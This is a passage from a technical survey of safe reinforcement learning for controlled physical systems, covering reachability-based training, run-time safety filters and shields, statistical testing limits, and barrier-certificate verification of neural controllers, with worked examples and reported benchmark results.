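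Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning trains a reward critic, a safety critic, a policy and a multiplier that depends on the state. The policy maximises the reward value plus the multiplier times the safety value. Where the safety value is negative, the multiplier rises until safety outweighs reward. If no policy can satisfy the constraint from a state, the multiplier there keeps rising, and the policy eventually maximises only the safety value.

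The parts learn at different speeds, so the slower ones stay nearly fixed while the faster ones update. The 2022 paper proves that this process converges under technical assumptions. It reports that the trained agents were persistently safe in common benchmarks and earned rewards competitive with those of other methods.

Training can converge without the safety critic being accurate. A policy trained to maximize reward tends to settle where its estimated safety value is close to zero, and a small overestimate there can make a doomed state look safe. The method learns its critic with the discounted safety equation, so a doomed state can have a positive value even without fitting errors. The paper describes the learned feasible sets as approximate.

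Its safety guarantee also applies only after training. The agent explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside, which caused more violations early in training. This may not matter in a simulator, but a physical robot would need other protection.

Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), from 2023, extends the approach to random transitions. It learns the probability that the policy will ever violate safety and uses it to weigh two aims. Where safety is possible, the policy maximises reward without violations. Elsewhere, it tries to return to the feasible set with as little discounted violation as possible. The second aim makes sense when the system can recover from a violation, such as speeding. If failure is permanent, the policy cannot return from a state where failure is unavoidable. The convergence proof is for locally optimal policies,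 and a learned probability close to zero does not rule out small repeated risks that add up over time.

FAWAC (2024) trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, so the agent can't try an action to see what happens. It imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to more reward than expected and less on those that led to more cost. This keeps the policy close to behaviour the data can support, which matters most when the recordings contain many unsafe trajectories with high reward. But recordings can't show that an untried action is safe, and if they contain no example of braking from high speed, reweighting them won't produce one. The method also measures safety by accumulated cost, so guaranteeing safety for all time would require additional knowledge of the system.

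### One value for reward and safety

The unified operator of Rao and colleagues builds the safety constraint into the task value. Leaving out disturbances, its equation for the joint value Q is

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K·l(x) } + γ min{ r + max over u' of Q(x', u'), S(x, u) }.

Here r is the reward, which is never negative, and S is the discounted safety value of the policy that picks the action with the highest Q. The constant K scales the margin, and therefore S, so that safety and reward are comparable in size. When neither minimum restricts the reward, the equation reduces to the ordinary one, r + γ max Q. When S is negative enough, the action gets a negative joint value however much reward it would bring.

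Q determines the policy, the policy determines S, and S limits Q. The update of Q is a contraction when S is fixed, and so is the update of S when the policy is fixed. The combined update need not be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can change the policy and make S jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update S much faster than Q. In the theory, the ratio of Q's step size to S's tends to zero, so S has practically settled each time Q changes.

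Their invariance theorem concerns joint values, Q, that separate safe from unsafe actions. Every action certain to keep the system in the kernel must have a value of at least zero under all disturbances. Every other action must have a value of −κ or lower, where κ is positive, under at least one disturbance that can push the system out. A controller that picks the action with the best worst-case value then keeps the system in the kernel. Under the theorem, if Q starts close enough to this condition, with every value off by less than κ/2, the idealised learning process moves it closer at an exponential rate, and every policy along the way is safe from every state in the kernel.

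The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The numbers of states, actions and disturbances are finite.
- The random errors in the updates average out, and the estimates stay bounded.
- At the original margin scale, S is at least σ below zero for the actions that leave the kernel, where σ is some positive number.
- K is at least ((1 − γ)R + κ)/(γσ), where R is the highest reward.

The assumption about S rules out the error that discounting causes. Suppose a state with margin 5 has an action that leads to state 10 of the earlier chain, where failure is certain after ten steps. At γ = 0.9, S for this action is 3.9, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. At γ = 0.99, S is −0.32, and the assumption can hold. A designer using the theorem must therefore know that γ is high enough for the slowest failures in the system.

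The starting condition is just as restrictive, because the theorem shows that training preserves a nearly correct separation of safe and unsafe actions, but not that training from random values finds one. The companion theorem on reward, which shows that Q converges to the best return any safe policy can achieve, also assumes that learning ends up near this separation. It requires an even larger K, at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)d), where d is the lowest safety value that the safe policies reach in the kernel. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and d = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If d is zero, no finite K meets the condition.

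Rao and colleagues first computed the joint value exactly, without a network, for a simple model of position and speed with 60,379 states. They tested four values of K, and none of the resulting policies violated safety. With K = 20,000, the policy matched the best safe return, but with K = 1,000 it fell short by 5.6 on average. A simpler method, which combined separate task and safety values and allowed only safe actions, fell short by 0.3. With a badly chosen K, the joint value can therefore earn less reward than the simpler method.

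### What the networks did

For larger systems, Rao and colleagues trained networks with their JointSAC algorithm. On each of 11 simulated tasks, they tested five trained policies for 300 episodes each while an adversary pushed the robot. The table gives the average violations per episode on four of the tasks. The safety filter replaces actions that a separately trained critic rates as unsafe. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian adjust a multiplier on average cost.

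| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stay upright | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 152.87 |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.56 |

JointSAC's average was 0.03 or lower on all 11 tasks and rounded to zero on seven. It also earned more reward than the filter on ten of the 11 tasks. On the hopper, its average reward was 3,267, compared with 1,170 for the filter.

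The averages don't show how much the policies differ. The hopper result has an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.08, apparently across the five trained policies. This is possible only if nearly all the violations came from one policy, which must have failed in about one episode in six. The 152.87 for PPO-Lagrangian also comes almost entirely from one policy. Training a single JointSAC policy for the hopper could therefore produce one that almost never fails or one that fails often.

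The experiments also departed from the theory. The safety critic learned only twice as fast as the joint critic, and its discount factor rose from 0.85 to 0.99 during training. The researchers chose K by hand, between 200 and 1,200, as the highest value that caused no violations or unstable training. They set the adversary's strength just below the level at which all methods had many violations. The low violation rates are therefore good evidence for these tasks and disturbances, but they may not hold for stronger disturbances.

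### Does the proof cover the trained network?

| Method | What the proof covers | What is known about the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Failure penalty | Every optimal policy in a deterministic system with bounded time to failure | Whether any finite penalty is enough remains open |
| Penalty with entropy | The most likely action in a finite deterministic system | Tests on two simulated systems |
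| Reachability constraint | Convergence of training | Persistently safe in benchmarks, with approximate feasible sets |
| Unified operator | Exact values that already nearly separate safe from unsafe actions | Almost no violations on 11 tasks |

None of these proofs shows that the trained network is safe. The proof for the reachability constraint comes closest because it covers gradient training, but the parameters can converge while the safety critic is still wrong. Rao and colleagues state that neural approximation breaks strict invariance. Many designers therefore also correct the policy's actions at run time.

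A network can still be exactly safe even if its value estimates are poor. As shown earlier, the doubling system stays in the set |x| ≤ 0.9 if each correction is within 0.1 of the ideal one. A network that meets this bound everywhere in the set therefore keeps the system there forever, whichever method trained it.

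## Correcting actions at run time

A safety filter checks each action the task policy proposes before it reaches the system, and replaces any that could make failure unavoidable. The safety guarantee then depends only on the filter, so the task policy can be an unanalysed or barely trained network.

### How a filter works

A typical filter has three parts. The first is a model that predicts the next state. The second is a control invariant set without failure states, which we can call the base set. The third is a backup policy that can return the system to the base set from nearby states and then keeps it there. At each step, the filter works as follows:

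1. Predict the state that would follow the proposed action.
2. From that state, simulate the backup policy for up to K steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches the base set without failing, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

In the doubling system x' = 2x + u, let the base set be |x| ≤ 0.5 and K be 5, with a backup policy that pushes towards zero as before. Suppose the system is at 0.9. If the task policy proposes u = −0.85, the next state would be 0.95. The backup policy would then move the system through 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2, which is inside the base set, so the filter accepts the action. If the task policy proposes u = −0.6, the next state would be 1.2, and five steps of the backup policy would end at 7.4. The filter rejects this action and applies u = −1, which moves the system to 0.8.

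A proof by induction shows that this protects the system forever. Call a state recoverable if the backup policy leads from it to the base set within K steps without failing. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the filter accepts the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the filter has just checked that it is. If the filter rejects the action, the system takes the first step of the backup path instead. The next state is then also recoverable, because either the rest of the path reaches the base set in time or the system was already in the base set and stays there. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore visits only recoverable states, none of which is a failure.

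The proof holds for any task policy, even one that acts at random or is designed to cause a failure. It requires exact predictions and a backup policy that never leaves the base set once inside. Outside the base set, the backup policy can be poor. If it often fails to return to the set, fewer states are recoverable and the filter rejects more actions, but the system stays safe.

### Where the look-ahead has to end

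A look-ahead of K steps can protect the system forever because the backup policy can always extend the path by another step inside the base set. If the filter only checked that the path avoids failure for K steps, there might be no safe next step, as with the earlier finite-horizon check. In the example, the backup policy avoids failure for five steps from 1.2, so this weaker check would accept u = −0.6 even though failure is eventually unavoidable from 1.2.

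The table shows the largest next state |x| that each check accepts in the doubling system, where the viability kernel is |x| ≤ 1.

| Look-ahead K | Path must reach \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | Path must only avoid failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 2.125 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 1.281 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 1.0088 |

A longer look-ahead brings both checks closer to the kernel, but only the first check never accepts a doomed state.

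### Computing the safe actions in advance

For a system with finitely many states, a designer can instead run the marking procedure once and store the safe actions for every state, so that the filter only has to look them up at run time. Oh and colleagues use "shield" for filters built on a finite description of the system and "safety filter" for those that work directly on the original, often continuous, states. Other researchers use the two terms more loosely.

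A precomputed shield can allow every safe action, whereas a look-ahead filter allows only actions after which its backup policy can recover within K steps. But the shield is a table with an entry for every state, so it has the same size limits as a grid computation. A look-ahead filter needs only K simulated steps per decision, or a few times that. A designer can shrink the table by grouping similar states, but must then forbid an action in the whole group if it is unsafe in any of the group's states.

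### When filtering costs no final performance

Many researchers have reported that filters slow down learning or lower the reward a policy can reach. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce final performance if it is perfect, meaning it leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action is safe here if every possible next state lies in the viability kernel.

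The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent can propose any action, but the actions it can carry out in each state are exactly the safe ones. The best value in the filtered environment therefore satisfies the same equation as the best value among safe policies. With discounted rewards, this equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

The result also covers imperfect training. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment never fails while the filter is in place, and its return is within ε of the best safe return. If training uses a failure penalty instead, a nearly optimal policy can fail with probability 1.

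The filter has to stay in place after training. An unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so the reward doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns.

Perfect filters are rare, because they require the whole viability kernel. A stricter filter may rule out the best safe policy, but by the same argument, the agent can still learn the best policy that uses only accepted actions, as long as the filter leaves those actions unchanged. Suppose the doubling system earns a reward of x at each step. The best safe policy stays at x = 1 and earns 1 per step. With the look-ahead filter, the best long-run reward is 0.75 per step for K = 1 and 0.984 for K = 5.

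Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. Both filters used the same learned backup policy. One compared a learned safety value with a threshold. It led to fewer violations than two methods without a filter, but did not eliminate them, as expected when the learned value is inexact. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepted the action if the car came to a near stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final reward of the unfiltered methods.

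The violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps of task training. Learning the backup policy took another two million steps beforehand, with no filter to prevent failures. Failures do no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot could not learn its backup policy this way. The car also has an unusually simple base set, since a parked car among fixed obstacles stays safe, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent state.

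### Learning a backup around a small proven set

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* shows how to build a backup policy for systems that cannot simply stop. The designer first proves that a linear controller keeps the system inside a small region around an equilibrium, such as steady hovering; no proof is needed outside that region. The designer then uses reinforcement learning, with the discounted arrival score described earlier, to train a policy to reach the region quickly and safely.

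The filter chooses the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, rather than switching between the proposed action and the backup action. It simulates the backup path from the current state and calculates how changing the present action would shift each later point on the path. This gives linear inequalities that limit how fast the safety margin at each point may shrink. The backup policy's own action always satisfies them, so an acceptable action always exists. The task policy can also be trained through this calculation, so that it accounts for the filter's corrections.

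In one test, a simulated vehicle had to follow a curve that reached 2.5 metres from the centre of a lane while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. Even a vehicle that followed the curve perfectly within that limit and stayed at the limit elsewhere would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes.

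| Method | Typical sideways error | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| New filter, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% |
| New filter, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% |
| Control barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% |
| Large failure penalty, no filter | 1.11 m | 100% |
| Small failure penalty, no filter | 0.53 m | 1.8% |

Model predictive shielding switches to a backup policy much as the four-step procedure does, and it has a similar proof. A vehicle using it still left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 0.67 metres, so an implementation can fail to meet a guarantee proved for the method.

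The learned backup helped because it could recover from more states. In a separate test with a longer look-ahead, the recoverable states covered 98.18% of the viability kernel, as computed on a grid with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This suggests that a learned backup can remove almost all the conservatism in a system with three state variables. However, the figure applies only to states with a speed of 5 metres per second, and it does not apply to the lane test, which used a shorter look-ahead.

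Another test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for a grid. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. It never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 episodes, and its typical position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres for the hand-designed backup. The safety came from the filter, since removing it from the trained policy reduced the share of safe episodes to 0%. Training with the filter improved tracking. When the filter was added only after training, every episode was still safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger.

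Each decision for the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for most robots. But the guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on hardware.

### When predictions are uncertain

A prediction error can make a correct filter accept a fatal action. Suppose each state of the doubling system can differ from the prediction by up to 0.05. With K = 5, the filter accepts a predicted next state of 0.98, but the system may land at 1.03, where it is doomed.

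If the designer knows this error bound, the filter can require the backup policy to succeed under any errors within it. The recoverable set then shrinks from |x| ≤ 0.984 to |x| ≤ 0.936. The outcome of the proposed action is also subject to error, so the filter accepts only predicted next states with |x| ≤ 0.886. The induction proof holds again, but the filter allows a smaller range of actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the known bound with an estimate learned from data. A Gaussian process predicts the next state as a normal distribution, which is wider where data are scarce. The filter propagates this distribution through the proposed action and then several steps of a linear backup policy, drawing an ellipsoid around the likely states at each step. It accepts the action if every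 ellipsoid contains no failure states and the last one lies inside a known invariant set.

If the check at step t is wrong with probability at most εₜ, the probability of ever failing is at most the sum of the εₜ. At a constant 10⁻⁵ per step, this bound is 1% after 1,000 steps and reaches 100% after 100,000, where it no longer guarantees anything. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the guarantee can cover unlimited time if εₜ shrinks fast enough, for example in proportion to 1/(t + 1)². If predictions really follow a normal distribution, the ellipsoids only need to grow slowly. To keep the total below 1%, they need to extend about 3 standard deviations at the first step and about 8 after a million steps.

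The guarantee would then depend on events with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to check with any realistic amount of data. The theorem also assumes that the estimated uncertainties are correct and that the true distributions are close enough to normal. Even for a normal distribution, the ellipsoids are smaller than the stated confidence requires, because the formula for their size is correct only for a single variable. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.999% of the probability contains about 99.89%.

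At the end of training, the filtered policies had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data. A filter that relies on a learned model is therefore least reliable early in training, unless the designer supplies good data beforehand.

The method also needs a backup policy and an invariant set from the start, even though the rest of the dynamics is unknown. When these were poor for a one-legged hopping robot, the filter replaced every action the task policy proposed. The robot always stayed safe but never did its task, and it earned only the reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots may need learned backup policies that work over larger regions.

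### Shields for unknown probabilities

For systems with finitely many states, a precomputed shield can also allow for uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample every action in every state and calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability. Their shield keeps the probability of ever failing at or below a chosen cap p, provided the true transition probabilities lie within these intervals.

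The shield keeps a risk budget, which starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and assigns a budget to every possible next state. A failure state has a budget of 1. Any other state needs a budget no smaller than the lowest failure probability that a policy can guarantee from there in the worst case. The shield allows the choice only if the expected next budget, under the least favourable probabilities, is no higher than the current one. The expected budget therefore never rises above p, and because a failure has a budget of 1, the probability of ever failing cannot exceed p.

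Suppose p is 5% and a shortcut causes failure with a probability between 2% and 4%. The shield uses the worst case, 4%, so the agent can take the shortcut once. If it survives, its remaining budget is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1%. The next time, it can take the shortcut with a probability of at most 26%, which uses up the budget. This budget covers unlimited time, unlike a fixed risk per step.

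The shield rules out only policies that could break the cap for some probabilities within the intervals. Its cost in reward therefore comes from the width of the intervals. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, and the shield's risk calculation is exact, the best policy under the shield falls short of the best safe policy by at most

2B · ηH/(κ + ηH).

Here η is the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, and H is the longest expected time until the system either fails or becomes permanently safe. The slack κ is how far the safest policy stays below the cap in the worst case. With H = 50 and κ = 0.05, an η of 0.001 gives a bound of B, which is too loose to be useful. An η of 0.00001 gives about 0.02B, but reducing the error a hundredfold takes roughly 10,000 times as many samples.

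The bound also requires the learned model to have the same possible transitions as the real system. A finite number of samples cannot show that a transition is impossible. If every action might lead to failure with some tiny probability, the worst-case chance of eventual failure is 100% from every state, so no shield can guarantee a lower cap. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

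They tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever one could be built. In one version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the cap. With more samples, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that knew the true probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and medium sample sizes. Each safety estimate used only 15 test episodes from each of three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than the tests are.

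### Filtering without a known backup

Eisele and colleagues build a filter that needs neither a backup policy nor a known invariant set. They start with recorded data and a definition of failure, and train several networks to predict the next state. Where the networks' predictions differ, the filter treats the model as unreliable. The filter learns inside the model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. As the filtered policy collects new data, the reliable region grows and the filter can allow more actions.

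The filter divides the possible actions at each state with a flat boundary and replaces any proposed action on the wrong side with the nearest allowed one. A network chooses the boundary's position and direction. Training rewards the network for staying safe and penalises it for restricting the task policy more than necessary.

In a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal, the method failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On this task and a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods. This is a large practical improvement for a system with no known backup policy.

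The method aims only to keep the system safe for a finite time T with high probability, so the induction proof doesn't apply. Even before time T, the guarantee depends on the learned model and filter being accurate.

### Restricting the policy instead

A designer can avoid run-time corrections by giving the agent only safe choices. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated quadcopter. At each decision, the agent chooses a controller from a fixed list. The controllers differ in how strongly they respond to errors in position, speed and other variables. If every controller keeps the system inside the same set, the agent can switch between them in any order without the system leaving that set.

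The proof doesn't establish this for a shared set. It uses a separate function to show that each controller is stable by itself, so the invariant sets can differ. Switching between stable controllers can make a system unstable. For example, suppose one controller moves the state (a, b) to (2b, 0) and another moves it to (0, 2a). Either one alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. Alternating between them, starting with the second, moves (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and the state keeps growing without limit.

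The quadcopter showed no such instability. Tsai and colleagues tested four ways of choosing controllers, including random choice, in 40 ten-second flights each, and no flight became unsafe. The learned policy switched controllers about 27 times per flight. Random choice switched about 987 times in a flight of 1,000 time steps, so the minimum time between switches that the researchers describe can hardly have protected those flights.

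These results suggest that the chosen controllers work well together, but they don't prove safety for all time. A proof would need one set that every controller keeps invariant, or a minimum time between switches long enough to rule out growth like that in the example. The agent could also use only the controllers on the list, even where other actions would be safe and earn more reward.

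## Testing and proving a finished policy

After training, the designer has a fixed policy, perhaps with a safety filter around it, and needs to know whether it is safe. Tests measure how often the policy fails under test conditions. A proof can cover all future time, but it applies to the deployed program only if the proof accounts for that program's errors.

### What tests can show

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 independent test episodes without a failure. A policy that fails in 0.3% of episodes would complete all 1,000 with probability 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The designer can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, n episodes without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at this confidence level, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure.

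The bound applies only to episodes of the tested length, with starting states and disturbances drawn in the same way as in the test, so it gives no guarantee for later times. If the cart that rolls 1 millimetre per step towards a cliff starts 2 metres away, it passes any number of 1,000-step tests because each reset returns it to its starting point. In a longer run, it goes over the edge after 2,000 steps.

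Extending the result to longer runs requires another assumption, such as a constant risk per step, and even then the result may be weak. At 50 steps per second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 20 seconds, so an hour contains 180 episodes. The 95% bound on the chance of failing within an hour is then 1 − 0.05^(180/1,000), or about 42%.

The designer must also choose the policy before the test. If 20 candidate policies each fail in 0.3% of episodes, each has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A designer who keeps the one that passes and quotes the 0.3% bound is overconfident. Repairing a policy after each failure and retesting it until it passes creates the same problem.

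Tests easily miss rare conditions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average, and only a formal check revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Testing single steps from random states doesn't show that a policy stays safe at all future times either. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) point out in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* that guarantees from sampled steps cover only a finite horizon, because the guaranteed probability falls to zero over unlimited time.

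### A one-step proof for all time

A certificate for a finished policy is a function h that meets three conditions:

1. At every failure state, h is negative.
2. At every starting state, h is zero or more.
3. Wherever h is zero or more, it is still zero or more after one step of the policy.

The system starts in the set where h ≥ 0. By the third condition, each step keeps it in that set, so it stays there forever. By the first condition, the set contains no failure state, so the system never fails. Wang and colleagues describe a certificate as replacing a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on individual states.

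In discrete time, the third condition must hold throughout the set, because the system can leave the set in one step from well inside it. In the doubling system x' = 2x + u, a policy might correct perfectly near |x| = 1 but choose u = 0 at x = 0.6. The next state is then 1.2, from which failure is unavoidable.

In continuous time the system can't jump, so it is enough to check that the policy never moves it outwards at the edge of the set. The usual check is that h isn't falling there, which works only if the gradient of h is not zero at the edge. Suppose the set is x ≥ 0 and x falls at a constant rate of 1, so the system leaves the set. If the designer chooses h(x) = x³, its rate of change is −3x², which is zero at the edge, so the check passes even though the set is not invariant.

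A control barrier function proves that some action keeps the system in the set, but the deployed policy may choose a different action. To certify the policy itself, the designer must either put the policy's own action into the third condition or add a filter that enforces that condition.

If transitions are random, a certificate can bound the probability of failure instead. Let R be a function that is never negative, is at least 1 at every failure state, and never rises on average from step to step. By the same argument as for the shield's risk budget, the probability of ever failing is at most the value of R at the start. If the average can rise by a small amount c per step, the bound over N steps is the starting value of R plus cN, which eventually exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee over unlimited time. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani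 and colleagues, 2021) surveys such certificates for finite and infinite horizons.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which is a candidate for the control barrier function h. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a reward of 1 for each step without failure and ended the episode at the first failure. With exact values, a state from which the system can stay safe forever has value 1/(1 − γ). If every state where failure is unavoidable leads to failure within H steps, the value of those states is at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). Subtracting a threshold between these two numbers from the value function gives a control barrier function.

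With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, safe states are worth 100 and doomed states at most 9.6. Tan and colleagues prove that a learned value also works if its error is less than half this gap, or about 45. A continuous network can't meet this condition where safe states border on doomed ones or failures, for the same reason as with the gap in the doubling system, although the paper describes the condition as very permissive. The allowed error also shrinks quickly as H grows, to 0.002 at H = 1,000.

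A learned value function can still be a valid certificate if it meets the barrier conditions. Tan and colleagues checked these conditions at sampled states in a task where a cart balances a pole. Averaged over five training runs, a plain network kept the pole up for 493 of 500 steps, but the conditions held at only 48% of the sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the range of possible values raised this share to 75%, while the share of states marked as safe fell from 77% to 48%. Near-perfect task performance was therefore little evidence that the value function was a certificate.

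More recent work treats proof as a separate step. Wang and colleagues present safety values and barrier functions as two ways to build the same kind of certificate. Chen and colleagues note that training usually enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled states, so a learned barrier function, like the binary critic, needs further verification.

### Checking every state with a grid

Checking the points of a grid can also cover the states between them if the designer knows how fast the certificate can change. Let g(x) be the value of h one step after state x. Suppose g changes by at most 5 per unit of distance and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point. Then g at any state is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 lower than at the nearest grid point. If g is at least 0.05 at every grid point, it is at least zero everywhere, and the third condition holds. The designer can skip a grid point only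 if no state within 0.01 of it belongs to the set.

The bound of 5 has to cover the policy as well as the system. In the doubling system, suppose the output of a policy network changes by at most 3 per unit of x. The next state, 2x + u, then changes by at most 2 + 3 = 5 per unit. Suppose also that h(x) = 0.9 − |x| and that the network gives the ideal correction at every grid point. Then 27 grid points, each covering a distance of 1/30 on either side, are enough to prove that the system never leaves |x| ≤ 0.9. At the outermost point, x = 0.867, the policy moves the system to 0.733, and g is 0.167, which equals the required 5/30.

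The check fails on the whole kernel, |x| ≤ 1, however fine the grid, because at a grid point a small distance r from the edge, g is only 2r and the check requires at least 5r. The proof works only on a set where the policy moves the system strictly inwards from the edge. A set must meet the same condition to absorb critic errors.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in a Hamilton-Jacobi computation. At a spacing of 0.02, a box with sides of length 1 needs 50 points along each side. The table assumes a million checks per second.

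| State variables | Grid points | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 16 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 10 | 98 million billion | 3,100 years |

These numbers are based on measuring distance as the largest difference in any one variable. If the bound of 5 refers to straight-line distance instead, the corners of each cell are further from its center, so the grid must be finer and six variables need about 3.5 trillion points.

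### Bounds over whole regions

A uniform grid wastes most of its points, because g is far above zero in much of the set and one coarse check could cover a large region there. Bound propagation makes such checks possible by calculating, layer by layer, limits on a network's output for all inputs in a region at once.

The simplest version of bound propagation tracks only the range of each unit. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network subtracts one copy of x from another. The ranges alone give a result between −1 and 1, although the true answer is always 0. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each unit's output with linear functions of the input, so the two copies cancel.

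Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend this method to the barrier condition in continuous time. The condition contains the product of the network's gradient and the system's rate of change, which is not linear. They use the fact that if a is at least a₁ and b is at least b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) cannot be negative. This gives

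ab ≥ a₁b + ab₁ − a₁b₁,

and the right-hand side is linear in a and b. They combine such bounds as follows:

1. Divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents.
2. Calculate bounds on the certificate and the barrier condition over each region.
3. Accept the region if the bounds prove that the conditions hold there.
4. Reject the certificate if the bounds prove a violation.
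5. If they prove neither, split the region along its longest edge and check both halves.

The algorithm therefore uses small regions only where the certificate or the barrier condition is close to zero. In one test, it verified a network with two hidden layers of 64 units in 1.66 seconds, using 1,432 regions. A general-purpose solver, which searches for a state that violates the conditions and tries to prove that none exists, took 635 seconds on the same network. For a larger network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, the algorithm took 145 seconds and the solver ran out of time. The tests ran on an old desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card.

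Splitting reduces the growth in computation but doesn't eliminate it. The hardest test needed 36 minutes and about three million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 units. The result also assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and that the controller can change its action at any instant. If a digital controller holds each action for a fixed time, the system could leave the set between decisions.

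*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds during training as well. An ordinary loss measures errors at sampled states, so a loss of zero proves nothing about the states in between. The paper's loss measures the worst possible error over whole regions. It is zero only if the bounds prove that h is negative on every failure state, is at least zero on every starting state, and strictly rises along the system's motion wherever h = 0. This last condition also rules out the misleading x³ certificate.

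The edge of the set moves whenever training changes the network, so the program must find it again in each round. To do this, the program repeatedly splits the state space and discards the pieces where h cannot be zero. When the loss reaches zero, training has produced both the certificate and its proof. If the loss stays above zero, the system may still be safe, since the certificate may be poor or the bounds too loose. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. The method applies to systems without a free choice of action, such as a finished policy combined with the system it controls.

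### Networks proved safe for unlimited time

A designer does not need to learn a certificate if the system already has a proven control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from an envelope and an invariant set proved in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. They then check that the network picks an allowed action in every state of the invariant set. The envelope's proof covers motion over unlimited time, so the verifier only has to examine the network's inputs and outputs.

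Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, illustrate this with a robot in front of a wall. Let p be its distance from the wall and v its speed towards it, which stays constant for one time unit after each decision. The envelope allows any speed from 0 to 10 that is at most p, so the robot can't hit the wall before its next decision. One controller they study sets v = 10 − 100/(p + 10). The next distance is then

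p − v = p²/(p + 10),

which is never negative. The one-step check passes, and the robot is safe forever.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied their method to experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. Each network has 270 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A separate network handles each previous instruction to the pilot, and the researchers checked eight of them for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. They proved two safe, in 17 and 21 minutes. Mapping all the unsafe regions for the other six took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. One network that had told the pilot to climb reversed the instruction and caused a near-collision six seconds later.

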